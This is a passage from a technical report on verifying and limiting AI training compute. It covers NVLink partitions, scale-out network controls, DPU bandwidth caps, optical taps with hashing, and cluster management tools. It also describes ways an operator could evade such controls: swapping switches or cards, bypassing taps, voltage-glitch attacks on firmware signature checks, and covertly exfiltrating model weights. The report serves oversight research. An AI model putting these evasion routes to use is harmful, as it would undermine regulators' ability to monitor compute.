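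Such a system could work in two ways. The GPUs could encrypt data for one another, which would keep the switches outside the trusted boundary but stop them from adding up gradients. Or the switches could hold keys, which would put them inside the boundary. It isn't clear from NVIDIA's description which design it uses. Even from outside the boundary, a switch could enforce a rule by blocking traffic or counting bytes. If it were inside, it could also examine the data, but customers would have to trust it with their models.

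Commercial demand for NVIDIA's confidential computing appears real. Techedt's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names 11 cloud providers that are adopting it, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. NVIDIA also supports attestation in facilities with no outside connection, which matters to a government that doesn't want its data centres to depend on an American company's online service. However, confidential computing protects customers who choose it, so a developer that trains models in its own data centre can leave it off.

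### What a governed switch could add

NVIDIA could turn partitions into a governance mechanism by making the controller accept only requests signed by a regulator. A signed request would list the approved GPUs, and the switches would block traffic for any others. Each GPU would have to prove its identity with a private key, as in the cluster limits described earlier. Factory numbers aren't enough, because an administrator can display them all with one command. Other companies' chips connected to NVLink through NVIDIA's NVLink Fusion programme would also have to prove their identity with private keys.

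The authorisation could also expire. If each rack needed a new one every 30 days, a regulator that discovered a violation could decline to renew it, and the rack would lose NVLink within a month. The check can't be only in the controller, though. On GB200, existing NVLink traffic continues while the controller restarts, which keeps a software crash from ruining a training run. This suggests that an operator could load an approved partition, shut down the controller and let a job run past the expiry date. The switch chips would need their own timer and would have to clear their routes when it ran out.

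Vera Rubin makes enforcement harder in another way. On a single-chassis GB200 system, the failure of one switch takes every GPU off NVLink, so a control that disabled one switch could shut down the whole rack's fast network. NVLink 6 can reroute traffic when a switch goes offline, and technicians can replace switch trays while the rack is running. All nine switch trays would need the control, because if only some had it, an operator could remove those and accept a lower speed.

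A rack without NVLink would still be useful. According to the partition guide, its GPUs can run separate jobs, and the network cards in the compute trays would still connect them. Each Rubin GPU would then have 200 GB/s in each direction, less than half the 450 GB/s that the much slower H100 has over NVLink. This would badly hurt the training of large models. But each GPU could still run a model with 100 billion parameters on its own, because the model needs only 200 GB at two bytes per parameter and a Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory. To turn a rack off completely, a regulator would need a control in the GPUs or the power supply.

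The switches could also count traffic. A signed total would expose a rack that an operator had declared idle but was using heavily. It would be much less helpful in telling training from inference, because both can keep NVLink busy. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token to a few of many specialised parts of the model. NVIDIA explains that spreading these parts across GPUs creates intensive communication between all the GPUs during both training and inference. Training and inference differ more in the traffic between racks.

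### Copying traffic from copper

A verifier who wants to know what the GPUs are computing could tap the links and examine the data, but copper links are hard to tap because they run so fast. In the latest equipment, one lane carries 224 Gb/s as a signal with four voltage levels. The signal can lose up to 45 decibels on the way, which leaves about 1/30,000 of its original power. The receiver needs sophisticated signal processing to recover the bits. Cankaya explains that any tap would need to do the same processing, and that it can't passively take a share of the signal without disturbing the rest.

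One way to tap the traffic is to put a retimer in the cable path. A retimer is a chip that receives a weakened signal, recovers the bits and transmits a clean copy. The tap would take a second copy from inside the chip. Cankaya puts the delay of current retimers at about 60 nanoseconds per hop and expects a longer delay at 224 Gb/s. Standard retimers don't output the recovered bits for a tap to read, so manufacturers would have to add that output. Someone would then have to fit the modified chips into a spine with thousands of cables.

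The other option is to copy the traffic inside the switch chip, where it already exists as ordinary digital bits. Cankaya calls this a "tapswitch". The extra circuitry would take up about as little space as the test circuits that chips commonly contain, and it wouldn't delay the original traffic. But only NVIDIA can add it, because outsiders can't modify the proprietary chip. Cankaya expects either option to be costly and complex, with at least a year of work before manufacturing could begin.

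Even a perfect tap couldn't store all the traffic. NVIDIA's product page lists 216 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for a Vera Rubin rack, counting both directions, or 3 terabytes per second for each GPU. The company's technical articles give 260 for the rack and 3.6 for each GPU. On the lower figure, the GPUs in one rack could send 108 terabytes per second, or up to 9.3 exabytes a day. Cankaya therefore expects a tap on the fast networks to record random samples. The operator couldn't store all the original data for later checks either, so the tap might have to keep the sampled data itself instead of hashes, which would increase the risk of leaking confidential information.

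If the GPUs encrypt the NVLink traffic they send one another, samples copied inside the switch will be unreadable without the keys. An operator can normally hand over keys after a job ends, but a trusted execution environment may withhold them even from the operator. The hardware that would help a regulator control which GPUs can communicate could therefore make it harder to check what they are doing. NVIDIA could design the GPUs to release old keys to an approved verifier, but it would have to avoid weakening the secrecy it sells to customers.

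### How little one rack can do

Even if NVIDIA solved all these problems and no GPU could use NVLink without permission, a developer could still train a frontier model by connecting many approved racks through the scale-out network.

A GPU in a GB200 rack can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. This is the "dense" speed, which excludes any gain from skipping zeros. If the GPUs achieve 40% of that speed in practice, a rack of 72 performs 7.2 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. California law uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, which would take one rack 44 years. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 800 racks.

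Newer chips and shorter number formats reduce these figures. The table uses the dense Rubin speeds on NVIDIA's product page and keeps the 40% assumption throughout.

| GPU and number format | Operations per second per GPU | Time for one rack to reach 10²⁶ | Racks for 5 × 10²⁶ in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, 16-bit | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 44 years | 804 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 28 years | 502 |
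| Rubin, 8-bit | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.3 years | 115 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 3.1 years | 57 |

The last two rows are optimistic for the developer, because some parts of training need more precise numbers and faster arithmetic leaves the chips waiting longer for data. Even so, a frontier run needs dozens of racks in the most favourable case and hundreds in the others. NVIDIA's projection for its 10-trillion-parameter example converts to about 890 Blackwell racks or 220 Rubin racks.

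A limit of 72 GPUs per NVLink domain wouldn't cap the size of a frontier cluster, because every rack in the cluster would comply. The NVLink switches couldn't detect that the racks were training a model together, because the gradients passing between racks go through the network cards.

A regulator could instead require a renewable authorisation for every rack. It would then know how many racks were in use and could refuse to authorise more than, say, 100 for one company. This would limit the company's total computing power rather than the connections between its racks, so it would work however the racks were joined. But the scheme would be demanding to run. With 800 racks and a 30-day term, the regulator would issue about 27 renewals a day. One failed renewal could stall an entire training run, because the replicas wait for one another before averaging their gradients.

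### The rack as something to inspect

A rack is also easier to keep track of than a GPU. It weighs well over a tonne and needs a purpose-built building, whereas a person can carry a single GPU. A register of racks would be short. NVIDIA says it is working with Noetra on a Japanese data centre with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. These would fill about 380 racks, few enough for inspectors to visit every one instead of relying on a sample.

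The racks' power use makes them hard to hide. NVIDIA's product page lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, so a 72-GPU rack accounts for about 180 kilowatts of the site's power. The 500 racks in the 16-bit Rubin example would need about 90 megawatts. They would also need plumbing for liquid cooling, with water entering at 45°C. NVIDIA says that coolant flows through Vera Rubin racks at nearly twice Blackwell's rate, but that the racks take up the same space and fit existing facilities without layout changes. Inspectors would therefore have to watch older AI data centres as well as new construction.

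Power readings may become less useful for working out what a rack is doing. Vera Rubin racks smooth the power swings of large training runs and have about six times as much local energy storage as the previous generation. This protects the grid, but an inspector with a meter outside the rack would see less of the pattern that distinguishes training.

The contents of a rack are harder to track than the rack itself. Trays slide in and out, and a rack can operate with some of them missing. NVIDIA says the new compute trays can be serviced up to 18 times faster. A compute tray has its own CPUs, GPUs and network cards, so an operator who moved it to another building with suitable power and cooling might be able to use it without the rack's NVLink switches. The chassis serial number wouldn't reveal the move because it is stored in the backplane, not in the tray. Inspectors would have to get signed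 proof of identity from the GPUs and check it against the register.

Repairs would change the register constantly. At the earlier example's 2% annual failure rate, 800 Blackwell racks would lose about three GPUs a day. Under the partition guide's existing repair procedure, an administrator moves a faulty tray into an "out for repair" partition, fixes or replaces it, and then returns it to its original partition. A regulator could require a signature for that last step and withdraw approval from any GPU that didn't come back.

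A register of NVL72 racks would also be incomplete, because NVIDIA sells Rubin GPUs in smaller servers, including a four-GPU version called NVL4. If the rules applied only to full racks, a developer could buy the smaller servers instead and connect them through InfiniBand or Ethernet.

### Larger NVLink domains

An NVLink domain can span more than one rack. NVIDIA's partition guide describes a version of GB200 with 36 GPUs in each of two chassis, connected by "trunk links" between their switches. The controller assigns these links to partitions. If some fail, it can keep a partition running at a lower speed or exclude some GPUs so that the others keep full speed. A governed controller could use the same ability to limit the interconnect inside an NVLink domain, by giving a partition only as many trunk links as its authorisation allowed.

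NVIDIA plans NVLink domains of up to 1,152 GPUs, the number in 16 current racks. At Rubin's speeds and 40% utilisation, one such domain would take about 21 months to reach 10²⁶ operations with 16-bit numbers, or 72 days with 4-bit numbers. Later GPUs will presumably be faster. A limit on domain size is almost irrelevant to frontier training at 72 GPUs, but would start to matter at 1,152. About 31 of these larger domains could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ run in 100 days with 16-bit numbers, so a regulator would have far fewer units to authorise.

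Cankaya expects that as copper domains grow, more kinds of traffic will stay within racks that outsiders can't easily monitor. Verifiers would have to rely more on the connections to storage and to the outside world. NVIDIA's roadmap includes optical connections built into the switch package, which could partly reverse this. Links that use them would run over fibre, which an independent party has a better chance of tapping, but monitoring the copper inside each rack would still require NVIDIA's help.

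## InfiniBand, Spectrum-X and the network cards between racks

Any training run that fills hundreds of racks has to send data between them over the scale-out network. In the earlier example of 804 Blackwell racks, if each rack holds one replica of a trillion-parameter model, it must average a two-terabyte gradient with the other 803 after every step. In a ring all-reduce, each rack sends nearly twice that amount, because the racks pass first partial sums and then the finished average around the ring. The 72 scale-out connections of a GB200 rack can send those four terabytes in just over a second. If the connections were a thousand times slower, every exchange would take about 18 minutes.

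This makes the scale-out network the most useful place to control cluster size. A developer can train a small model inside one rack without using it, and low-communication methods reduce the data that must cross it, but a conventional frontier run on current racks needs it. A rule could be enforced in the switches, the network cards or the fibre between them.

### One manager or many switches

InfiniBand has a central controller called the subnet manager, a program that runs on a switch or a server and sets up every device in its part of the network (the subnet). It works outward from its own port, collecting each device's type, factory-assigned 64-bit number and list of ports. It uses this information to map the subnet, then gives each port a short address, works out the routes and writes a forwarding table into each switch. A port can't carry ordinary traffic until the manager activates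 it.

The manager also assigns partition keys, 16-bit numbers that determine which ports can communicate. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit marks the port as a full or limited member. Limited members can communicate with full members but not with one another. Every ordinary packet carries a partition key, and the receiving card drops the packet if the key doesn't match one in its table.

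This arrangement suits a data centre that is supposed to run only inference. The storage servers could be full members and the inference replicas limited members, so each replica could load its model but couldn't send gradients directly to another replica. But partition keys don't restrict speed, so a storage server could collect gradients from all the replicas, average them and send back the result. A regulator would therefore have to control the storage servers too.

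The subnet manager is also well placed to count the active devices in its subnet, because its map includes all of them. But a subnet has only 49,151 addresses for individual ports, so a cluster of 804 racks, with 57,888 GPUs, would need several subnets, each with its own manager. A regulator would then need to know that the operator had disclosed every subnet.

The operator's network administrators control the InfiniBand subnet manager. A 64-bit management key can protect each port's settings, so that the port rejects changes from anyone without the key. A regulator could hold the key instead, or run the manager, but the operator would still own the switches. Unless a device keeps the key in permanent memory, it will accept a new manager after a restart. Switches also keep forwarding data when the manager stops, so a regulator couldn't end a training run just by shutting down its manager.

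Ethernet, including NVIDIA's Spectrum-X, has no equivalent of the subnet manager. Each switch has its own operating system and settings, and switches commonly work out routes by exchanging information with their neighbours. Administrators usually write one set of rules and use automation software to copy it to every switch, but the network doesn't depend on that software. To check a rule about which cards can communicate, a regulator would have to examine every switch that connects to a card. NVIDIA's 9,216-GPU design has 128 such switches.

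Ethernet switches give administrators finer control over speed than InfiniBand does. The switches can cap the data rate on each port or drop traffic between particular groups of addresses. An InfiniBand manager can set the speed of a link, but only in coarse steps inherited from older equipment. In Spectrum-X, the switches also report congestion to the cards, which slow down in response. Nvidia built this to keep traffic moving, but it means the cards can already adjust how fast they send.

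An operator could avoid a rule built into the switches by buying different switches. NVIDIA says its latest DPU, BlueField-4, supports both InfiniBand and Ethernet, so a server with this card could move from a governed InfiniBand network to an ordinary Ethernet one without changing the card. A rule built into the card's firmware could stay with the server.

### A checking processor on the data path

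Petrie and Aarne would put their guarantee processor on the network card if they couldn't build it into the GPU. Everything a GPU sends over the scale-out network passes through a card, so a processor there can count, encrypt or block the data even if neither the GPU nor the server can be trusted.

Cloud companies already use similar hardware for commercial reasons. A customer who rents a whole server can change any software on its main processor, so the cloud company needs somewhere else to enforce its own rules. The best-known precedent is Amazon's Nitro cards, which keep network and storage controls on separate hardware. NVIDIA sells BlueField DPUs for the same purpose. According to NVIDIA, BlueField-4 isolates infrastructure management from the customer's work. It is a substantial computer itself, with 64 processor cores and up to 128 GB of memory.

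NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* describes two services that such a card can run. One turns the DPU into a router, so the server no longer controls where its data can go. The other, DOCA Argus, reads small parts of the server's memory at the hardware level to look for threats in AI workloads. A regulator could conceivably use this access to check which program is running. Developers would probably object to that much more strongly than to a count of bytes, because the same memory may contain their models and data.

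All of this protects the operator from its customers, but the operator has the DPU's administrator password and physical access to the card. To constrain the operator, the card would have to reject any change to its rules that lacked a regulator's signature. Because of secure boot, NVIDIA would have to supply or approve the firmware that does this. The operator would also have to be prevented from swapping the card or installing a second one beside it.

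The checking processor could take several forms, including a replacement card or a processor built into the GPU. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker could more easily separate the card from its GPU. They suggest retrofitting existing hardware with a secure enclosure and giving the card's supply chain extra protection.

New firmware for existing cards would avoid the hardware replacement, but it would be exposed to any weaknesses in those cards. One well-known attack disturbs a chip's supply voltage just as the chip checks a firmware signature. If the chip isn't protected against this, it can accept an invalid signature and run the attacker's firmware.

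A processor in the cable path would not require changing the server's own network card. AMD describes a mode like this for its Pensando Salina DPU, which takes only power from the server, needs no drivers installed there and is managed over the network. The server's software therefore has little chance to interfere with it. A technician could still bypass the device with another cable, so inspectors would have to seal the connections or check them.

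Petrie and Aarne also consider plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot. They note that an NVL72 compute tray has eight storage drive slots, some of which may be free, and that NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read GPU memory directly. Such a device could gather evidence about a workload but couldn't block its network traffic, and a sophisticated operator might feed it false data through the components between it and the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential computing also currently blocks these devices from reading GPU memory.

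### Limiting bandwidth at the tray

The simplest job for a checking processor is to limit how fast a group of GPUs can communicate with the rest of the cluster. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) report that the engineering company Amodo Design used DPUs in 2026 to prototype bandwidth limits on individual trays. They call the work a success and evidence that limits are viable. They don't give the speeds the prototype reached or say whether anyone tried to defeat it, so it is stronger evidence that a DPU can apply a limit than that an operator couldn't remove it.

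Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype shows why the location of the limit matters. They ran monitoring software on two servers with two GPUs each, and it reported network traffic to a database. This took little effort, but they describe the result as "trivially spoofable" because the operator controls both the software and the servers. The software also monitored only the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each server. A complete version would have to cover every other card and the management network. Moving the limit to a DPU takes it out of reach of the server's software, but the operator can still get to the DPU.

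In an NVL72 rack, a bandwidth limit on each tray has to account for NVLink. Suppose the limit is 1 Gb/s per tray. The 18 trays can combine their gradients over NVLink and then each send a different part of the result, so the rack can send 18 Gb/s. At that rate, a two-terabyte gradient takes about 15 minutes to leave the rack, compared with nearly four and a half hours over a single 1 Gb/s connection. A regulator would therefore need to set the limit for the rack and divide it among the trays.

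The DPUs in NVIDIA's racks connect the trays to storage and users, while gradients travel through separate network cards. A limit on the DPU alone would not affect the gradients, so someone would have to remove or disable the other cards and send all traffic through the DPU. The four GPUs in a Vera Rubin tray have a combined 6.4 terabits per second of scale-out bandwidth, and matching it would take eight BlueField-4s. An inference-only tray doesn't need that speed, so one BlueField-4 could be enough. The method would be cheap for a data centre that had given up large-scale training, but expensive for one that wanted to switch between training and inference.

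Even an inference-only tray occasionally needs a fast connection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that loading a model exceeded the limit they had set, although the inference that followed stayed below it. They observe that loading moves data in one direction, while training has to send gradients out as well as receive them. A DPU could therefore let data in from storage quickly while tightly limiting what goes out. They also suggest loading models from a server that the verifier trusts, which could first check that the operator is allowed to run the model.

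A limit only needs to count data, so it works even if the operator encrypts everything, and it reveals little about the operator's business. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* claims that network constraints would make covert training of a new frontier model at least 350 times less efficient. That figure comes from the company's own modelling of likely training methods, not from an attempt to train under the constraints. A limit can't show which model the operator is running or what the operator is using it for.

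### Recording traffic with taps

To answer those questions, a verifier needs evidence of what the messages contained, which the network taps in Cankaya's scheme provide. On an optical link, the splitter would send the tap perhaps 5% or 10% of the light. The tap timestamps and hashes each message and signs the record with a key stored in the device. The signature lets the verifier confirm that the record came from a genuine tap and that nobody has changed it, and the timestamp stops the operator from matching a suspicious message to work done on another day. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also takes this approach, fingerprinting the traffic that enters and leaves a cluster instead of putting controls in each chip.

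The operator has to keep the original messages in a form that reproduces the hashes exactly. This is hard because networking software wraps each message in headers, some of which contain random values, and operators don't normally keep the headers. Cankaya suggests either hashing only the contents or storing the headers as well, which would roughly triple the storage the verifier needs. Hashing only the contents takes less storage, but an operator could hide information in the headers.

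The operator also has reason to distrust the tap, because a dishonest verifier could build one that sends out pieces of a secret model disguised as hashes. Cankaya proposes putting a second splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes to the verifier, which gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator has the original messages, so it can recompute the hashes and look for discrepancies, but it can't alter what the verifier receives. The two sides then don't need a chip they both trust, which matters because a globally trusted chip supply chain would be, in Cankaya's view, a monumental logistical challenge.

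Some ways to leak information would remain. A corrupted tap could send genuine hashes but encode a secret in their order or timing, so Cankaya would send the hashes in a fixed order, in batches at regular intervals. The verifier could also guess a short, common message, hash the guess and look for a match. The tap can prevent this by dividing the data so that each hashed block has too many possible contents to guess.

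Cankaya proposes active taps for the connections to the outside world. An active tap receives each message, holds it briefly and sends it on, so it can remove signals hidden in the timing or the headers. But the operator can then reach its own cluster only through the verifier's device, which might secretly edit the messages. Passive taps on both sides of the active tap would let the operator compare the messages entering it with those leaving it.

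A verifier could copy the traffic in an existing data centre without NVIDIA changing a chip, by adding splitters and off-the-shelf programmable chips to the optical links. Copying traffic inside a switch or over copper needs a vendor's help. There is a precedent in finance, where traders have an incentive to hide what they do and regulators need complete records. The German stock exchange has installed dozens of devices that record and timestamp traffic. However, a passive tap can only reveal a violation, not stop it.

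### Hashing at network speed

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tests whether ordinary hardware can hash traffic fast enough to keep up with one 400 Gb/s link, which carries about 50 gigabytes a second. The number of hashes depends on packet size, because the link carries 595 million packets a second at the smallest Ethernet size and about 32 million at 1,500 bytes.

These volumes affect the choice of hash. Two different packets will occasionally have the same hash by chance, and this happens sooner with short hashes. At 595 million packets a second, Amodo's formula gives an average of nine seconds before the first such collision with 64-bit hashes, and about 1,200 years with 128-bit hashes. The hash also has to withstand forgery. Amodo shows how an attacker can change the amount in a payment message from 1,000 to 9,000 and keep the same CRC32, a common checksum, by adjusting a few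 characters of padding.

Amodo first tried hashing on a server with 32 processor cores. With packets of 1,500 bytes or more, the two fastest methods, AES-GMAC and SipHash, could keep up with traffic at almost the link's full speed, but no method could do this with the smallest packets. Using a server that large for every link would be impractical in a data centre with 10,000 or more links to monitor.

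NVIDIA's BlueField-3 did worse. Its 16 cores were too slow, and its encryption hardware levelled off at about 162 Gb/s because each packet had to cross the card's memory twice. The card can encrypt at 400 Gb/s as data pass through, but it doesn't make the resulting fingerprint available separately. Amodo concludes that some verification plans will need programmable or custom chips. It also thinks a DPU with 32 to 64 cores might be fast enough. BlueField-4 has 64 cores, but it has to handle links that are twice as fast.

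The two fastest methods both use a secret key, which makes mutual checking difficult. If only the verifier has the key, the operator can't recompute the hashes to check that the tap isn't leaking anything. If the operator has it too, AES-GMAC no longer protects against forgery, and SipHash wasn't designed to resist forgery by someone who knows the key. One solution would be to change the key regularly and reveal each old key only after the operator has committed to its stored copy of the traffic. Cankaya instead assumes SHA-3, which has no secret key, and estimates that hashing and parsing a 400 Gb/s link would use less than a quarter of a programmable chip that costs about $4,000.

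With 1,500-byte packets and 128-bit hashes, one link would generate about 45 terabytes of hashes a day, roughly 1% of the traffic it carries. A commenter on Amodo's post suggests combining the hashes into chains or trees and storing only the final value of each, which would make the record much smaller. The operator would still have to keep the original traffic.

### What taps would cost

Cankaya estimates the cost of parts for three groups of links as a share of the data centre's total cost. The estimates exclude the physical security needed to stop an operator from bypassing the taps.

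| Links | What the taps record | Share of data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|
| External connections | All traffic | Below 0.01% |
| Storage | Hashes and timestamps for all traffic | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between GPUs | Random samples | About 0.2–1.5% |

External taps are cheap because little data needs to leave each unit of GPUs. The earlier figure of 0.77 Gb/s for a 256-GPU unit is based on speeds published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Cankaya assigns six of the unit's 32 servers to reading prompts and 26 to generating answers at 14,800 tokens a second each. Incoming prompts add about 0.014 Gb/s, so an ordinary 10 Gb/s network card could monitor the whole unit.

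A data centre with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 such units and would send roughly 600 Gb/s. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 as a safety margin, giving 60 Tb/s. Handling that would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, which has 200,000 GPUs, cost about $9.3 billion according to the research institute Epoch AI, so the taps would add just under 0.01%. The margin is useful because the calculation covers only text. Cankaya found that a fast image generator produces about 300 times as much output per GPU-hour as a language model, or about five times as much once the wrapper around each token of text is counted.

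Storage traffic is heavier but comes in bursts, mostly when the operator loads a model or saves its progress. The storage links of a 256-GPU unit can carry 25.6 terabits per second, but Cankaya assumes average use of 6%. If units shared equipment, the taps could work with capacity for 3 terabits per second each, as long as the operator avoided saturating all the links at once. The parts cost roughly $35,000–60,000 for a $12 million unit, which matches the 0.3–0.5% in the table. An appendix to Cankaya's note gives 0.6–0.75%, but the listed prices add up to that only if the operator also has to replace some transceivers.

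The links between GPUs carry too much data to record in full. The connections from one 256-GPU unit to the others can carry about 205 terabits per second, counting both directions. Cankaya would put a splitter on every link and send the copied signals to an optical switch, which connects one randomly chosen link at a time to a programmable chip. Recording 0.01% of the traffic this way would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's cost. The estimate rises towards 1.5% for links deeper inside the unit, partly because many of them use fibre that is harder to tap.

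A 0.01% sample can be enough to catch an undeclared training run, because training sends gradients constantly for weeks. Suppose 1% of the tensors (blocks of numbers) that GPUs exchange belong to such a run. If the verifier checks 300 random samples, there is a 95% chance that at least one comes from that run. For the check to work, the operator has to label each tensor with its job, layer and training step, and a trusted facility has to repeat that part of the computation. Sampling is much weaker against training methods that exchange data rarely, because a few short bursts could easily fall between samples.

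### Where the taps might fail

As with NVLink, encryption hinders taps mainly when a trusted execution environment hides the keys from the operator. Cankaya suggests leaving the tapped links unencrypted and relying on the taps to expose anyone who tries to steal customers' data. But the taps would only detect theft, whereas encryption prevents it, and leaving the links unencrypted would mean giving up a feature that NVIDIA is working to extend.

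A tap also misses any data that takes another route. Some data centres keep their compute, storage and external networks physically separate, while others run several of them over the same switches, which creates more paths to cover. The management network is another path. In the Blackwell racks, its 1 Gb/s ports give 256 GPUs a total of 64 Gb/s, about 80 times the external traffic in Cankaya's example. That is slow for conventional training, but if software on the trays could send data through those ports, they would leave a large gap in a system designed on the assumption that every other link is under control.

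Cankaya argues that perfect external taps would make all the others unnecessary, because anyone running a secret job has to send instructions in and get results out. The argument depends on how much data an operator could hide in traffic that looks legitimate. Cankaya guesses about 100 bits per second under strict rules about message formats. At that rate, smuggling out a two-terabyte model would take some 5,000 years. Cankaya also estimates that smuggling out 0.1% of a 100,000-GPU cluster's inference output would require up to 3.2 megabits per second, a rate at which the same model would take 58 days. Nobody has measured how much an operator could actually hide, and Cankaya calls this the most important unknown for external taps. An employee could also carry the model out on a few drives, so the taps would also require searches at the door.

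The optical parts are unproven as well. Each link has limited light to spare, and a splitter uses some of it. Cankaya's calculations suggest that a 5% or 10% split is feasible on single-mode fibre, the type common on longer links, but measurements from Meta's data centres show that many links in service receive much less light than others. Even a small extra loss would make some of the weakest links fail, and a brief fault on one link can interrupt a whole training run. Taking only 5% reduces this risk but leaves the tap with a faint signal, which would probably need amplifying on the 1.6-terabit links now arriving. A link may also spread its data over several fibres, and the tap would have to recombine that data.

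Mistakes in the record could cause political trouble even if the hardware works. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a failed hash check doesn't reveal its cause, which could be cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray flipping a bit. False alarms could destroy the agreement if a verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but a verifier that accepts every excuse lets cheaters blame the equipment. The essay recommends testing to identify the common false positives before anyone relies on the system.

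Manufacturing would slow a worldwide rollout. At one optical switch per 256 GPUs, the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates are in use worldwide would need about 58,600 switches. The industry made about 10,000 in 2023, and Cankaya cites a forecast that output will exceed 50,000 by 2029. Cankaya therefore expects external taps to come first, storage taps within about a year, and taps on the links between GPUs over several years. The links between GPUs carry the gradients, so for some time a verifier would have to infer the size of a training run from the data entering and leaving the building.

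## Cluster management software

A cluster's management software records the size of each training run, so the operator doesn't have to infer it from network traffic. To start a run, an engineer requests a certain number of GPUs from a program called a scheduler, which assigns free ones to the job and records which they are. Other programs map the network, look for faults and measure how hard each GPU is working. No chip, switch or network card has all this information. But the operator controls the machines that store it, so a regulator has to consider how much of it an administrator could change.

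### NVIDIA's tools and their replacements

The NMX-Controller program manages NVLink in an NVL72 rack. An older program, Fabric Manager, does the equivalent job for smaller servers with NVLink switches. NVIDIA's *NMX Telemetry (NMX-T) Documentation* also describes NMX-Manager, which analyses measurements from across a data centre and can change the configuration of network or computing equipment in response.

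NVIDIA sells Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) for InfiniBand, which monitors the network and includes a subnet manager. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reads each GPU's temperature, power use, errors and activity. According to TechSpot, DCGM is a local diagnostics tool with no central display, so operators usually connect it to other software.

The NVIDIA Collective Communications Library (NCCL) carries out all-reduce and similar exchanges between GPUs. It is part of the AI workload rather than management software, but it has the most direct information about which GPUs are exchanging data.

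NVIDIA's Base Command Manager installs and monitors the software on a cluster's servers, and Mission Control combines it with other tools for running large AI data centres. NVIDIA also sells a scheduling system called Run:ai, which can total its measurements by server, group of servers, cluster or workload, according to NVIDIA's *Metrics and Telemetry*. The workload total is closest to what a rule about training runs would need.

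| Function | NVIDIA's tool | Does a cluster need it? | Open option |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink routes and partitions | NMX-Controller or Fabric Manager | Yes, to use NVLink through switches | None in common use |
| InfiniBand management | UFM | It needs a subnet manager, but not UFM | OpenSM |
| GPU measurements | DCGM | No | DCGM is itself open source |
| Exchanges between GPUs | NCCL | It needs a library of this kind | NCCL is itself open source |
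| Scheduling and cluster setup | Run:ai, Base Command Manager, Mission Control | Large clusters need a scheduler, but not NVIDIA's | Slurm, Kubernetes |

The NVLink controller is the hardest program to replace, but it manages only one NVLink domain. The programs that cover a whole cluster all have open alternatives. If NVIDIA added a reporting rule to Mission Control, for example, an operator could avoid it by switching to Slurm.

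The default settings are also suited to a trusted operator. NVIDIA's *gRPC Interface* states that the connection other programs use to read NMX-Telemetry's data is unsecured by default. Even with encryption on, an administrator could alter the data before sending it. NVIDIA also advises operators to reduce their measurements to a short list of alerts, because they don't need every number from every product. That is sensible for finding faults, but operators might not have kept the data a regulator needs six months later.

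### NVIDIA's requirements for AI clouds

NVIDIA rents GPUs for its own service, DGX Cloud, from companies it calls NVIDIA Cloud Partners. *NVIDIA Requirements for AI Clouds* (NVIDIA, 2026), which reached version 2.4 in September, applies to partners that supply capacity to NVIDIA, and the rest of the industry can use it as a reference. The February version described the requirements more broadly, as standards for partners operating AI clouds built on NVIDIA GPUs.

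Partners must provide an interface that lists the switches between each server and the network's core, with a permanent identifier for each switch. For NVL72-class systems, it also gives the server's NVLink domain. A scheduler needs this information because GPUs that share a switch can exchange data in fewer hops. Another interface reports each server's GPU count, region, customer account and project, and whether it is in use.

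Someone with access to both interfaces could draw a map of the cluster and count its GPUs. The map would show which GPUs could work together, but not which are working together, because neither interface has to list jobs. The map may not match the cables exactly, since NVIDIA lets one "switch" in the list stand for a group of connected equipment.

The partner also has to send measurements and logs covering NVLink, the scale-out network, the connections to users and the management network. The logs include those from UFM and from the programs that manage each NVLink domain. At least 99.95% of these records must be available within 120 seconds.

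DGX Cloud receives all of this data as a customer. NVIDIA's requirements also forbid any customer from observing another, so if a partner owns 50,000 GPUs and rents 10,000 of them to NVIDIA, the data should cover only those 10,000. The requirements don't let NVIDIA see what its partners' other customers are doing, or let a regulator see anything.

NVIDIA tests some of the requirements with its own software. Where no clear test exists, it relies on self-grading and review. This is reasonable between a supplier and a large customer, who will soon notice if the GPUs are slow or missing. A regulator wouldn't be using the GPUs, so it would have fewer chances to catch a false answer.

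Still, the requirements are a useful precedent because they show that a powerful buyer can ask cloud companies to describe their clusters in a standard way. NVIDIA wants partners to offer the same services to all their customers instead of building them for NVIDIA alone, so giving a government access to the same interfaces would take little extra engineering.

Partners that run Kubernetes for their customers must use officially certified versions, with no proprietary variants, which makes it harder to put a rule in the scheduling software. A version with a built-in reporting rule would conflict with this requirement unless the Kubernetes project adopted the rule itself.

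### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA also offers monitoring software to owners and renters of its GPUs. It announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers install themselves. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported on 13 May that the service, now named Fleet Intelligence, was generally available. It is free, but NVIDIA's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence* says that customers have to apply for access.

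The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. NVIDIA says the agent collects data on the server, its GPUs, NVLink and the network, including power, temperature, utilisation and errors. By default, it sends the data to NVIDIA's cloud service every minute. The customer can view the data on a dashboard and download an inventory. The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period.

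The service also uses attestation to check, once a day or on request, that each GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. Fleet Intelligence supports GPUs from Hopper onwards, but attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

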